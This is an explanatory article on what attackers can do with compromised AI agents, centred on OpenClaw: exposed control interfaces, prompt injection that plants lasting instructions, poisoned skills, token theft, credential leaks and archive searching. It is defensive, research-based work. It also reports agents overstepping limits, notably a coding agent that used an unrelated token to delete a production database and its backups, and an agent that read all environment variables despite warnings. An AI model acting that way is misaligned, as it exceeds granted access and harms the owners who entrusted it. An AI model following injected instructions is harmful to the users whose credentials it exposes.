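# What attackers can do with a compromised AI agent inside a company: credentials, message archives, system commands and containment

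## What a compromised agent is and how attackers gain control of one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, sort email and look things up in internal records, so they give them access to files, passwords, chat systems and often a command line. A compromised agent is one whose actions an outside attacker can steer through the text it reads, its settings, its add-ons or its stolen login tokens. The attacker can then use whatever the owner gave the agent. Agents have also broken into systems with no attacker steering them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*), but the subject here is agents that an attacker controls.

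In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their own systems) and founder of the security firm Dvuln, searched the public internet for copies of an AI agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, is an open-source personal assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger had released two months earlier. It runs on the owner's own computer or a rented server and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram. The owner can also configure and command it through a web page called the control interface. O'Reilly found hundreds of these pages using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

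MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the American nonprofit's regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists what was exposed on the pages O'Reilly could enter. The page displayed the agent's configuration file, which held credentials in plain text. (A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or token.) These included keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram bot tokens, Slack logins, and links that attach a new device to a Signal account. The Slack logins matter most for companies, since they mean that someone had connected the agent to a Slack workspace. O'Reilly could also type requests into the page's chat window, and the agent ran system commands for him, on at least one server as root, the account with no restrictions. The conversation history was also accessible, and Krebs on Security (2026) quotes him describing it as "months of private messages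 and file attachments, everything the agent has seen". MITRE lists copying those archives as something O'Reilly could have done, and it classifies the episode as an exercise, its label for researchers' demonstrations.

A single point of entry therefore gave access to credentials, stored messages and a command line, which an intruder in an ordinary network usually has to obtain separately. O'Reilly pointed to another power specific to agents. The owner sees messages and results through the agent, so whoever controls it can withhold some of them or rewrite a reply before the owner reads it.

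Some of the interfaces had no password. O'Reilly got into others that did, because OpenClaw was designed to accept any connection from the same computer without a password, on the assumption that anyone already using the machine was its owner. Many owners, though, put a reverse proxy in front of the agent. A reverse proxy is a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often to handle encryption or to let several services share one address. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent, every request it passes on reaches the agent from that machine. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, traced the fault to OpenClaw's source code, which checked the proxy's address instead of the visitor's and so treated a stranger connecting over the internet as the owner.

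O'Reilly reported the fault, and the developers fixed it on 26 January. The corrected code checks for the note a proxy attaches about where a request came from, and no longer treats the request as local if the owner has not listed that proxy as trusted. On the same day, the developers made a password or token compulsory. Before that, an agent with neither was open to anyone who could reach it. Fogel and Cohen, who published through the firm Pillar Security, also put a decoy agent online, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with text. The more capable ones bypassed the model and requested the configuration and chat history directly from the control interface. The decoy recorded only attempts, so it does not show how many real owners lost data.

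Much larger counts of servers reachable from the internet circulated within days. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 reachable instances on 31 January, most of which still required a token. SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and judged 12,812 of them open to remote code execution, which would let an outsider run commands on them. "Exposed" can mean several things, and Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* uses separate terms for a server that answers from the internet, a server that a search engine can identify as OpenClaw, and a control interface that admits people without valid credentials. Tens of thousands of servers were reachable and identifiable, whereas O'Reilly's hundreds are control interfaces that turned up in a search, and some of those would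 not have let him in. MITRE says only that some lacked authentication. The only breakdown comes from the blog HackingPassion, which lists eight panels with no authentication, 47 with working authentication and the rest somewhere in between, but its total of more than 1,800 does not match the hundreds in other accounts.

### The parts of an agent

The model in an AI agent takes in text and produces text, and cannot access a file or a mailbox on its own. A surrounding program gives it a list of tools, each for one kind of task, such as fetching a web page, reading a file, sending a message or running a command. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Anyone who can shape the text the model reads therefore has some influence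 over the actions the agent takes.

An agent uses outside services such as Slack, email or a customer database through connectors. Many connectors run on OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The agent has to store these tokens, along with the keys for its model and any other secrets it needs. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, an analysis from the AI security firm HiddenLayer, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw kept all of these unencrypted in one file.

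The agent's memory keeps facts about the owner, preferences and standing tasks from one conversation to the next. OpenClaw stores this memory in ordinary text files that the agent itself can edit. At the start of each session, the program copies several of these files into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

None of these capabilities is alarming on its own, since password managers also store secrets and email programs also hold archives. OpenClaw puts them all into one program with one set of permissions, and MITRE (2026) found no internal boundaries between its file access, credentials and network access. O'Reilly told The Stack that a single compromised agent becomes "a skeleton key to someone's entire digital life". Company agents vary a good deal in what access they combine. A customer-service agent may have no command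 line but still hold a token for the whole customer database, while a coding agent may have a command line but no access to email. An attacker's reach, meaning the systems and data they can get to from one compromised agent, directly or in steps, starts from whatever the owner connected to it.

### Why an agent acts on a stranger's instructions

Long before language models, security engineers called the underlying problem the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose an office printing service can write to every folder because it has to keep logs, and any employee can tell it where to save a copy of a document. An employee with no access to the accounts can then tell the service to save its copy over the accounts file. The operating system allows this because the service has permission, so the employee overwrites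 the file without stealing a password.

Like the printing service, an agent acts with its owner's permissions but takes in text from everyone else, through emails, web pages, shared documents and chat messages. If a stranger's text leads it to forward a contract, the mail server receives a valid login and a well-formed request. Krebs on Security quotes the firm grith.ai applying the phrase to the attack on the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

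The known remedy in conventional software is to check each request against the permissions of the person who made it. The program therefore has to know who made the request, which is difficult with a language model because the system prompt, the owner's request, the web page a tool fetched and the result of the last command all reach it as one long sequence of text. With a database, a programmer can send the command and the values through separate channels so that the database never runs a value as a command, but a model receives everything through one channel.

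Developers use special markers to divide the sequence into sections, and they train models to prioritize the system prompt and the user and not to follow instructions that appear in tool results. Models keep to this priority most of the time, but no separate mechanism enforces it when they don't. Outsiders can also imitate the markers. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw labelled outside content as untrusted only when it came from certain sources, and that the labelling was easy to get around. They conclude that a model cannot enforce access control once its input includes untrusted text.

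Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because owners often want the agent to act on what it reads. An agent that handles a client's email has to take the client's requests from the email, and nothing in the text shows that the owner would approve of "please send me the revised invoice" but not "please send me the other clients' invoices". MITRE also found that OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of add-ons identically, with no trust level or expiry date. As a result, a sentence from a stranger's website can come back weeks later looking like something the owner said.

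OpenClaw was built hastily, and McCauley and colleagues blame it for much of the problem. "OpenClaw does not fail because agentic AI is inherently insecure," they write. They blame defaults that gave the model full access to the computer and left almost every security decision to it. Steinberger called it an unfinished hobby project that most non-technical people should not install. But MITRE's catalogue also contains working prompt injections against Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini, which are not hobby projects. Most likely, the mixing of instructions and data affects every agent built on current models, and the design around the model determines how much an attacker gets out of it. OpenClaw is near the insecure end of the range, so it illustrates the mechanisms well but is a poor basis for estimating how a carefully configured company agent would fare. Asked about the problem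 for 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly described it as "manageable" rather than "solvable".

### Degrees of control, and the exposed interface

"Compromised" covers a wide range. It helps to separate four degrees:

1. **One action.** The agent does a single thing the attacker wanted, such as sending a file, and the influence ends with the session.
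2. **Lasting instructions.** The attacker's text sits in the agent's memory, add-ons or system prompt and steers later sessions too.
3. **The settings.** The attacker can read and change the configuration, including which tools the agent has and when it must ask for approval.
4. **The whole host.** The attacker runs commands on the computer where the agent lives, outside any sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can touch.

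MITRE's investigation, published in February 2026, covers four OpenClaw cases dated between 25 January and 3 February. Together, they span every degree on the list. All four are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what an attacker can do, but not how often attackers do it.

O'Reilly's exposed interfaces are the earliest case. An attacker who takes this route gets access to the settings immediately and doesn't need to fool the model, because the control interface is designed to accept commands. Through the chat window, the attacker can also use every tool the agent has. O'Reilly obtained root access inside a container, a common kind of sandbox, so it did not give control of the host. It did give access to everything the owner had placed in the container, including credentials. An attacker who can change the settings may also be able to change the ones that keep the agent in its container,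 and reaching the host would then take little more work.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This route requires the least from the attacker, who can use an email or a web page and needs no login or contact with the owner's machine. A basic injection produces one action, using only the tools the agent has at that moment, and only if the model follows the instruction.

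In a demonstration by HiddenLayer, a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and text on the page led the agent to run a script from the researchers' server. The agent's command tool ran without a sandbox and without asking the user for approval, so the researchers controlled the host with the user's permissions. The script also added a few lines to a text file that OpenClaw copies into its system prompt. By default the agent works through the tasks in that file every 30 minutes, and the new lines were instructions to check the researchers' server for further tasks.

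From then on, the agent fetched new instructions by itself, and the researchers used it to collect the file of keys and tokens. Starting a new conversation does not help the owner, because the program rebuilds the system prompt from the altered file each time. MITRE describes the result in the terms used for conventional malware, as a persistent implant under remote command, but here the owner installed the program on purpose and the attacker only edited a file it reads.

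One web page could give attackers lasting remote control because the agent was designed to run commands without approval and to be able to rewrite its own standing instructions. If both design choices had been different, the same page might have caused a single unwanted action or none at all. Sources disagree about the approvals. McCauley and colleagues write that OpenClaw never asked before running a tool, but O'Reilly told The Stack that it asked so often that people clicked "Allow" without reading. They may have been describing different versions or settings.

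### Poisoned skills

A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as posting to a social network or working with spreadsheets. OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry, ClawHub (called ClawdHub in January). According to MITRE, third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory. A poisoned skill therefore lets an attacker plant lasting instructions in the agent as soon as it is installed. If the agent has a command line and no sandbox, the attacker also gains control of the host machine.

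Skills are harder to check than ordinary software because much of a skill is written in plain language. O'Reilly told The Stack that reading the file is not enough to know what the agent will do, since that depends on how the model interprets it. If a malicious skill calls for a dangerous step, the agent may also try to convince its owner that the step is necessary.

O'Reilly tested this route by publishing a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. When someone used it, the agent contacted his server and displayed a warning that an attacker could have done real harm. In MITRE's detailed record, the agent running the skill is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the risk extends beyond OpenClaw.

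The published figures for this experiment conflict. MITRE's February summary lists more than 4,000 downloads of the skill within an hour, but O'Reilly told The Stack, "I inflated my skill's download count to over 4,000," and 404 Media reports that he wrote a script to do it. The registry did not limit repeat requests or check whether they came from the same person. The fake count attracted users, who could sort skills by popularity and took a high number as a sign of safety. According to MITRE's longer record, 16 different users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. That is a small number, but not a reassuring one for a brand-new joke skill. The Stack places the developers who downloaded it in seven countries.

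Criminals were already using the same route. McCauley and colleagues report skills on ClawHub that led OpenClaw to install Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and personal data from Macs. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes five techniques found in circulating skills, including changing what an agent does the next time it starts. ClawHub responded by scanning new skills, but Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. Two of them delivered password-stealing software for Macs. These reports are much firmer evidence of real attacks on OpenClaw than exists for the attack HiddenLayer demonstrated.

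### Stolen tokens

The most powerful token an attacker can steal opens the agent's own control interface. MITRE's remaining case concerns a flaw, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-25253, that exposed this token. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 let a web link set which server they connected to and sent the owner's token to that server without asking, so an attacker only needed someone to click a malicious link once.

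Owners who had followed the usual advice and kept the interface off the internet were vulnerable too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack worked even on agents that accepted connections only from their own machine, because the victim's browser, which runs on that machine, made the connection. The token gave the attacker access to the settings, where they could remove the safeguards between the agent and the host. According to MITRE, the whole sequence took milliseconds. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which on 3 February rated the technical impact as total and listed exploitation as being at the proof-of-concept stage. The fix was already out by then, but when McCauley and colleagues examined the OpenClaw servers visible from the internet, roughly a third were running versions older than the patch.

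Another kind of token gives access to the user's account with the company that runs the model. MITRE's catalogue describes an attacker who already has access to a computer, takes the login token from an AI desktop application running there, and uses the account as if they were the owner. The attacker can read past chats and uploaded files. They can also add text to the account's memory that acts as lasting instructions in every new conversation, and they can do this without having to get text past the model's defences.

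The last kind opens a connected service. The attacker presents the agent's token to that service and receives whatever the agent was entitled to, without steering the agent and perhaps without ever interacting with the model. In 2025, thieves used tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat agent this way to get at the business records of Drift's customers. This counts as no control in the four degrees above, but it can still be the most damaging outcome because the service will normally accept a valid token. Cleaning or deleting the agent does not end the attacker's access, because the token works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

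## How credentials are exposed

Intruders in ordinary networks often collect passwords by credential dumping, which means copying many credentials at once from where a system stores them. On Windows, for example, the process that handles logins keeps password data in memory so that users don't have to retype their password each time they open a shared folder. An intruder with administrator rights can copy that memory. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, lists this as OS Credential Dumping. A separate entry, Credentials from Password Stores, covers theft from browsers, keychains and password managers. In both cases the secrets have some protection from other programs, so the attacker needs special rights or a way around the protection, and security software monitors for attempts.

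An agent's credentials usually have much less protection. O'Reilly could read OpenClaw's credentials on a settings page because the program stored them as plain text. ATT&CK covers this under Unsecured Credentials, which includes passwords and keys that people leave in files, command histories and chat messages. ATLAS adds entries specific to agents. Credentials from AI Agent Configuration covers keys in an agent's settings, and AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting covers secrets that an attacker collects through the agent's own tools, for example by having it search a document store. Agents can also expose secrets through the model's context, which older systems lacked. The context is the text the model is working on at a given moment, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it can obtain any keys it contains.

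### One key, from setup to log file

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to work with the company's billing service. The agent needs the service's API key, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The quickest way to provide it is to paste it into the chat, which puts the key in both the agent's context and the saved conversation. Some developers instead write it into an instruction file, a text file in the project folder that the agent reads at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* measured how often these files leak keys from code repositories, the shared project folders that sites such as GitHub host. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an instruction file, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Most of these developers had apparently kept keys out of their other documents and made an exception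 to get the agent working.

Developers also often leave credentials in connector settings. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connectors (Stocks, *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year*). Anyone with access to the project folder can read a key in an instruction file or a connector's settings, and if the developer uploads the folder to a public repository, the key becomes public too. Deleting the key later doesn't help much, because the repository's history keeps the earlier versions.

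Agents also save keys that nobody meant to store. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command on the developer's machine, and one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again." TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that choosing this option saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project, along with any password the developer typed into the command. The developer may not know the file exists.

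The security company Apiiro searched public repositories for these files, and accounts of its totals differ. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in repository histories, shared settings files and saved agent conversations, for a total of 2,282. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, gives 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file. If Slashdot is right, the totals may differ because some files held more than one secret.

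Developers are usually advised to put the billing key in a .env file, a short text file of project settings, because they can configure their tools never to upload that file. But any program running under the developer's account on their computer can open the file without a password, and the key stays there until someone deletes the file.

When the agent starts, the key typically goes from the file into an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program and that the program passes to every other program it starts. This keeps the key out of the code, but it also gives the billing key to every script, test and skill the agent launches, even those unrelated to billing. Each copy lasts as long as the program holding it runs, which may be seconds for a script but weeks for an always-on assistant like OpenClaw.

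The model doesn't need to see the key, because the surrounding program can attach it to each request, as credential brokers do. In practice, the key often gets into the model's context anyway. Docker, which makes container software, describes a typical route. A developer asks the agent to connect a project to an outside service, and the agent opens the .env file to find the key's name. The file also contains the key's value, so the model now has both. It may then copy the real value into a configuration file or test where a placeholder should go, and the next upload may include it.

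A key in an agent's context is exposed to more people than a key in a file. The company that runs the model receives it with the rest of the conversation, and anyone whose text can steer the agent may be able to make it repeat the key. The key stays in the context for the rest of the session unless the program trims older text, so an afternoon task can expose a key that the agent needed only in the morning.

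The last copies are in logs and memory, and these tend to last the longest. OpenClaw records every tool call in full, including any credentials, in a log file that the agent can read. If someone later asks the agent to check the log for errors, its reply may include the billing key. A key saved in the agent's memory is loaded back into the context with every new session. A talk abstract, Cyber Conference's *How AI agents are leaking your secrets* (2026), describes a monitoring system that has scanned public sources for agents' leaked secrets since March 2026. The abstract lists plain-text credentials in memory files, and secrets that users had pasted in conversation logs.

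By this point the developer would have to find and delete six or seven copies of the key. Even then, the key would work until someone revoked it, and people often don't. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* reports that 64% of the secrets that first leaked on GitHub in 2022 still worked in 2025.

### Skills that print their keys

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents' add-ons, called skills, leak credentials. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a big marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates using a keyword search and an analysis of where each skill's code sends its data. They then ran every candidate in an isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent.

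Each container held fake credentials with a unique mark, so if one turned up in a log, a file or a network request, the researchers could tell which skill had exposed it. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it read. They saw suspicious behavior in 1,427 skills. Many skills have a good reason to send a key somewhere, so three reviewers compared what each of these skills did with its description, and they cleared 907. The other 520 had confirmed leaks. That is 3.1% of the sample, and the same rate across the marketplace would be about 5,200 skills.

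Of the 520, the reviewers judged 83 malicious and 437 careless. Most of the carelessness came from lines that print a value to the screen, which programmers often add while testing and forget to remove. This is fairly harmless in an ordinary program, where only the person at the keyboard sees the output, but an agent passes whatever a tool prints to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access token and the refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens after the old one expires. The researchers confirmed in the sandbox that text from an outsider could then extract the tokens.

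Printing of this sort accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. The paper's abstract gives this share as 73.5% of vulnerabilities, but that counts only the careless skills. The share of all 1,708 problems in the study is 59%. Another 249 problems were keys written directly into a skill's code or documentation, a mistake MITRE lists as the software weakness Use of Hard-coded Credentials. Seventy-seven skills passed the credential on the command line, where other programs on the same computer can usually see it. A skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that any program on the machine could read. An attacker with that key could sign software as the developer.

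Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials "during normal execution". "Normal" here can only mean that the skill was doing its usual work and needed no special privileges, because many of the leaks required an attacker. In 237 of the careless skills, the leak depended on hostile text and appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 200 leaked in at least two ordinary runs, so close to half of the careless skills exposed credentials with no attacker present.

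The paper also attributes the keys in the code to AI coding tools, since 72% of those cases came from projects whose records mentioned an assistant such as Copilot or Claude. This is weak evidence because people who write skills for agents are likely to use agents to write them, so the share might be just as high among skills with no leaked keys.

In 76.3% of the affected skills, a reviewer had to read the plain-language instructions together with the code to recognise the leak, but the usual scanners for leaked keys look only at code. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after the researchers reported them. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that other people make and keep, because deleting a key from the original does not delete it from the forks. The study covers one marketplace and counts skills, not installations, so we can't tell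 from it how many people had a key exposed.

### Three versions of the same agent

Even without bad skills, an agent could still expose secrets through its own handling of them. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, using OpenClaw and two related agents. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs the agent's tools under a different user account from its main program. SeClaw is a research version with a sandbox, checks on skills and memory, and input and output filters. The researchers ran each agent with five models on 406 tasks, using the real software in a container and simulating only the outside Google services. They planted marked credentials in the agent's working folder, then searched nine places where they might appear, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs.

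Of the tasks, 146 tested whether the agent would leak credentials during work that looked legitimate. Some tested plain-text storage, where a reasonable request about the project's configuration leads the agent to open a file of secrets, and others tested the logs. In another group, several agents shared a workspace, so one agent inherited credentials meant for another. The table gives the attack success rate for all 146 tasks, which is the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

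| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 17.1% |

NemoClaw's separate accounts made almost no difference, which makes sense because the tools still need the credentials to work, and an ordinary message can expose a credential whichever account the tool runs under. SeClaw helped the two OpenAI models a great deal, but the other three did worse on it than on plain OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues trace some of the reversals in their benchmark to the way SeClaw sends messages. It makes the model fill in a form with fixed fields, and some models put the actual credential in a field, whereas on OpenClaw the model writes the notification freely and can leave the secret out.

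An agent can leak a lot despite a low success rate in the table. The researchers also scored how many of the planted credentials leaked, giving more weight to database passwords and cloud keys than to lesser tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked about a third of the weighted total on OpenClaw, where the success rate was 8.2%, but about 6% on SeClaw, where the success rate was twice as high. The weighted score is probably more useful for measuring leaked credentials, since an agent may hide one key and reveal another in the same task.

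A separate set of tasks dealt with memory, including cases where the agent saved sensitive data there as a by-product of ordinary work. SeClaw checks its memory and can roll it back to an earlier state, but this defence didn't catch the attacks, whose average success rate was only one percentage point lower than on OpenClaw. Plug-ins are pieces of code that load directly into the agent's main program. Harmful ones succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, because the plug-in's code never goes through the model and so the model can't refuse it. SeClaw avoided the problem by not loading such plug-ins, which also excludes any useful ones its owners might have wanted.

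All five models date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The tasks are also artificial, so the percentages do not estimate how often real agents leak. They are more useful for comparing designs, where the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of platform.

### Tools written to steal

A skill can expose a credential by carelessly putting it where an attacker might find it, or it can be malicious and collect the credential itself. One of the 83 malicious skills that Chen and colleagues identified offered weather forecasts and secretly sent the user's credentials file to an outside address.

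*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily someone could produce malicious tools in quantity. It starts from the premise that a tool runs with the agent's access to files. The tool normally sees only the parts of the user's request and conversation that the agent passes to it, but it can open the .env file, the agent's memory and the company documents that the agent consults. An attacker who gets a tool installed therefore doesn't have to trick the model into revealing a key, and only needs the model to choose the tool for an ordinary task.

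MalTool lists 13 harmful behaviours, including searching for credentials and then using them to run up charges on the victim's accounts. The researchers built a system, also named MalTool, that prompts a coding model to write a tool with one of these behaviours. The system checks that the tool works and differs enough from earlier ones, and tries again if either check fails. The researchers used it to make 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. They also collected 10,573 harmless tools from public sites and hid malicious code in 5,727 of them, leaving the advertised function intact. The average cost per working tool ranged from 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' safety training did not prevent them from writing the malicious code.

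Hu and colleagues then ran existing detectors on the results, including VirusTotal and three scanners designed for agents' tools. The detectors missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. This is a serious problem for marketplaces, which would have to rely on such scanners to check large numbers of uploads. The experiment took place entirely in a laboratory and nobody installed the tools, so it shows that they are easy to make and hard to detect, but not how many victims they would have. Attackers already appear to be using real marketplaces. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on OpenClaw's own registry.

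### Malware that asks the agent, and agents in build pipelines

Malware can also use an agent already on the victim's computer. In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. When installed, these versions ran a script that searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and posted what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Security companies that examined the script reported that it also checked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to look for files likely to hold secrets.

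In the Nx case, the attackers' code was already running on the machine and could read the same files without the agent. The agent gave it a search tool that somebody had already installed and trusted. A conventional credential stealer needs a list of places to look, whereas an agent can work from a description of what to find and determine where it might be on that particular computer. An agent can also refuse, so it is less reliable than a script. The case shows that a company can't judge an agent's exposure only by who can send it messages, because any program on the same machine may be able to start it.

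Agents in build pipelines can also expose credentials. A build pipeline automatically tests and assembles software whenever somebody proposes a change, and it often holds credentials for publishing the software. Companies have begun to use coding agents there to review proposed changes. In public projects, strangers can propose changes, so the agent reads their text in an environment that contains valuable credentials. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated in April 2026 that such text could lead coding agents to disclose those credentials. Nobody is watching a chat window in a pipeline, so an odd reply from the agent may go unnoticed for some time.

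### Leaks without an attacker

In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November on a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find a configuration file it needed, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead. The passwords were for production systems, the ones a business runs on, and included tokens for a human-resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, despite earlier warnings.

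A model's account of its own behaviour, such as the "confession" the article emphasizes, is poor evidence of what happened, because the model can produce a plausible admission as easily as a plausible denial. The record of tool calls would be a better source for a company in this position. The sequence of events is still believable because nothing in it is unusual. An agent that needs one value and has permission to read all of them will sometimes read all of them. Each new session also starts without the previous one's experience unless someone has written the lesson into the agent's memory or instructions.

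Exposure begins when a company puts the agent to work. An intruder who arrives in month six can search six months of logs, transcripts and memory files, and may find keys that the agent currently has no access to. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to control an agent, because the agent has already put the credential somewhere public. Knostic, a company that sells protection against such leaks, says this happened to its chief executive, Gadi Evron. Claude Code put his key for Google's Gemini models into a test file and uploaded the file to a project he was working on.

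It is unclear how common this is. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets newly exposed on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024, and code written with AI assistance leaked secrets at about double the rate of other code. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people may use them more for connecting services, which often involves keys anyway. But the mechanism Docker describes would produce such a gap.

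Some leaks take a form that a company's tools would not detect. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how developers asked coding agents for before-and-after screenshots of a change. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images, so the agents created public repositories and put the screenshots there. Researchers at the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images exposed this way, from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records and a payments console. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, where a check of the company's own account would not find it. Scanners for leaked secrets read text, so they would also miss a password visible in a screenshot.

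Agents also find and use credentials that nobody gave them for the task. GitGuardian describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to car businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The owner had never connected the agent to that database. But the agent could read the file containing the token, so an attacker controlling the agent could have used the token too.

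## Searching message archives and business records

Passwords and keys also end up in chat threads, emails and customer-support tickets. Someone pastes a key into a message because a colleague needs it quickly, and the chat system keeps the message for years. An intruder who can search a company's messages may therefore find working credentials without opening any configuration files.

Old messages also describe the company's systems in plain language, including which ones are failing and who looks after them. They show who approves payments, which supplier is waiting for money and who is away this week. They contain hundreds of samples of each person's writing, which help an attacker impersonate that person.

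An attacker who has read a company's messages knows its employees' names, which can help in impersonating a colleague to another agent. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests set in simulated workplaces. In each of eight cases, the researchers used hostile text to try to extract five planted secrets from an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the files and messages referred to colleagues by name, all 40 secrets appeared in the agent's output. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, 19 did. They think the agent could no longer match an email's sender to a colleague mentioned elsewhere in its files. The drop is large, though eight cases is a small sample.

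### How an agent searches, and with whose permissions

When a user asks a question in Slack AI, the question-answering feature of the workplace chat app Slack, the program searches for messages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer from them. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes the search as covering the public and private data the user can access. An agent with a Slack or email connector works in much the same way, except that the model writes the searches and can run more after reading the first results.

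An intruder with a stolen login has to guess which words employees used, open the results one by one and decide which matter. This can take days in a large archive. A compromised agent can do this work from a description of what to find, as in the Nx attack. After a single request, it can try several wordings, read hundreds of messages and return the few that are useful.

An agent's search results depend on whose permissions the connector uses. Some connectors use the permissions of the person asking, so the agent finds only what that person could have opened. This is still broad access, because most employees can open far more than they ever read. In Slack, every full member can search every public channel, including those they have never joined. Other connectors use a single account for everyone, so the agent can reach whatever that account can reach, even if the person asking could not.

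The search also returns text from anyone who can write to the archive. A hostile message in a forgotten channel has no effect until someone asks a question that matches it. The program then puts the message into the model's context alongside the company's private messages.

### Reading, searching and speaking for the owner

Attackers can use an agent's access to messages in three ways, and each needs something different.

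Attackers can read the agent's own conversation history, as O'Reilly could on the exposed OpenClaw servers. They need access to wherever the agent or its provider stores the history, but they don't need a connector. The history contains only what has passed through the agent, which means the owner's requests, the files the owner attached and whatever the tools returned.

Attackers can search the company's message archive through the agent's connector or with a token stolen from it. This gives them access to messages that employees wrote years before the company had an agent, including messages from people who have never used one.

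Attackers can also change what the owner sees if they have some influence over the agent's answers. An owner who asks for a summary of the morning's email may never open the emails, so a false summary can be as effective as a false email. If the agent has a connector with permission to write, attackers can send messages in the owner's name. These messages come from the owner's real account, so they pass the checks that companies use to catch forged addresses, and the attacker can answer follow-up questions in the same thread.

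### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass promising ones on to the sales team. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought it in 2024. Drift connects to the systems where its customers keep their records, especially Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and customer support, so it held OAuth tokens for many companies.

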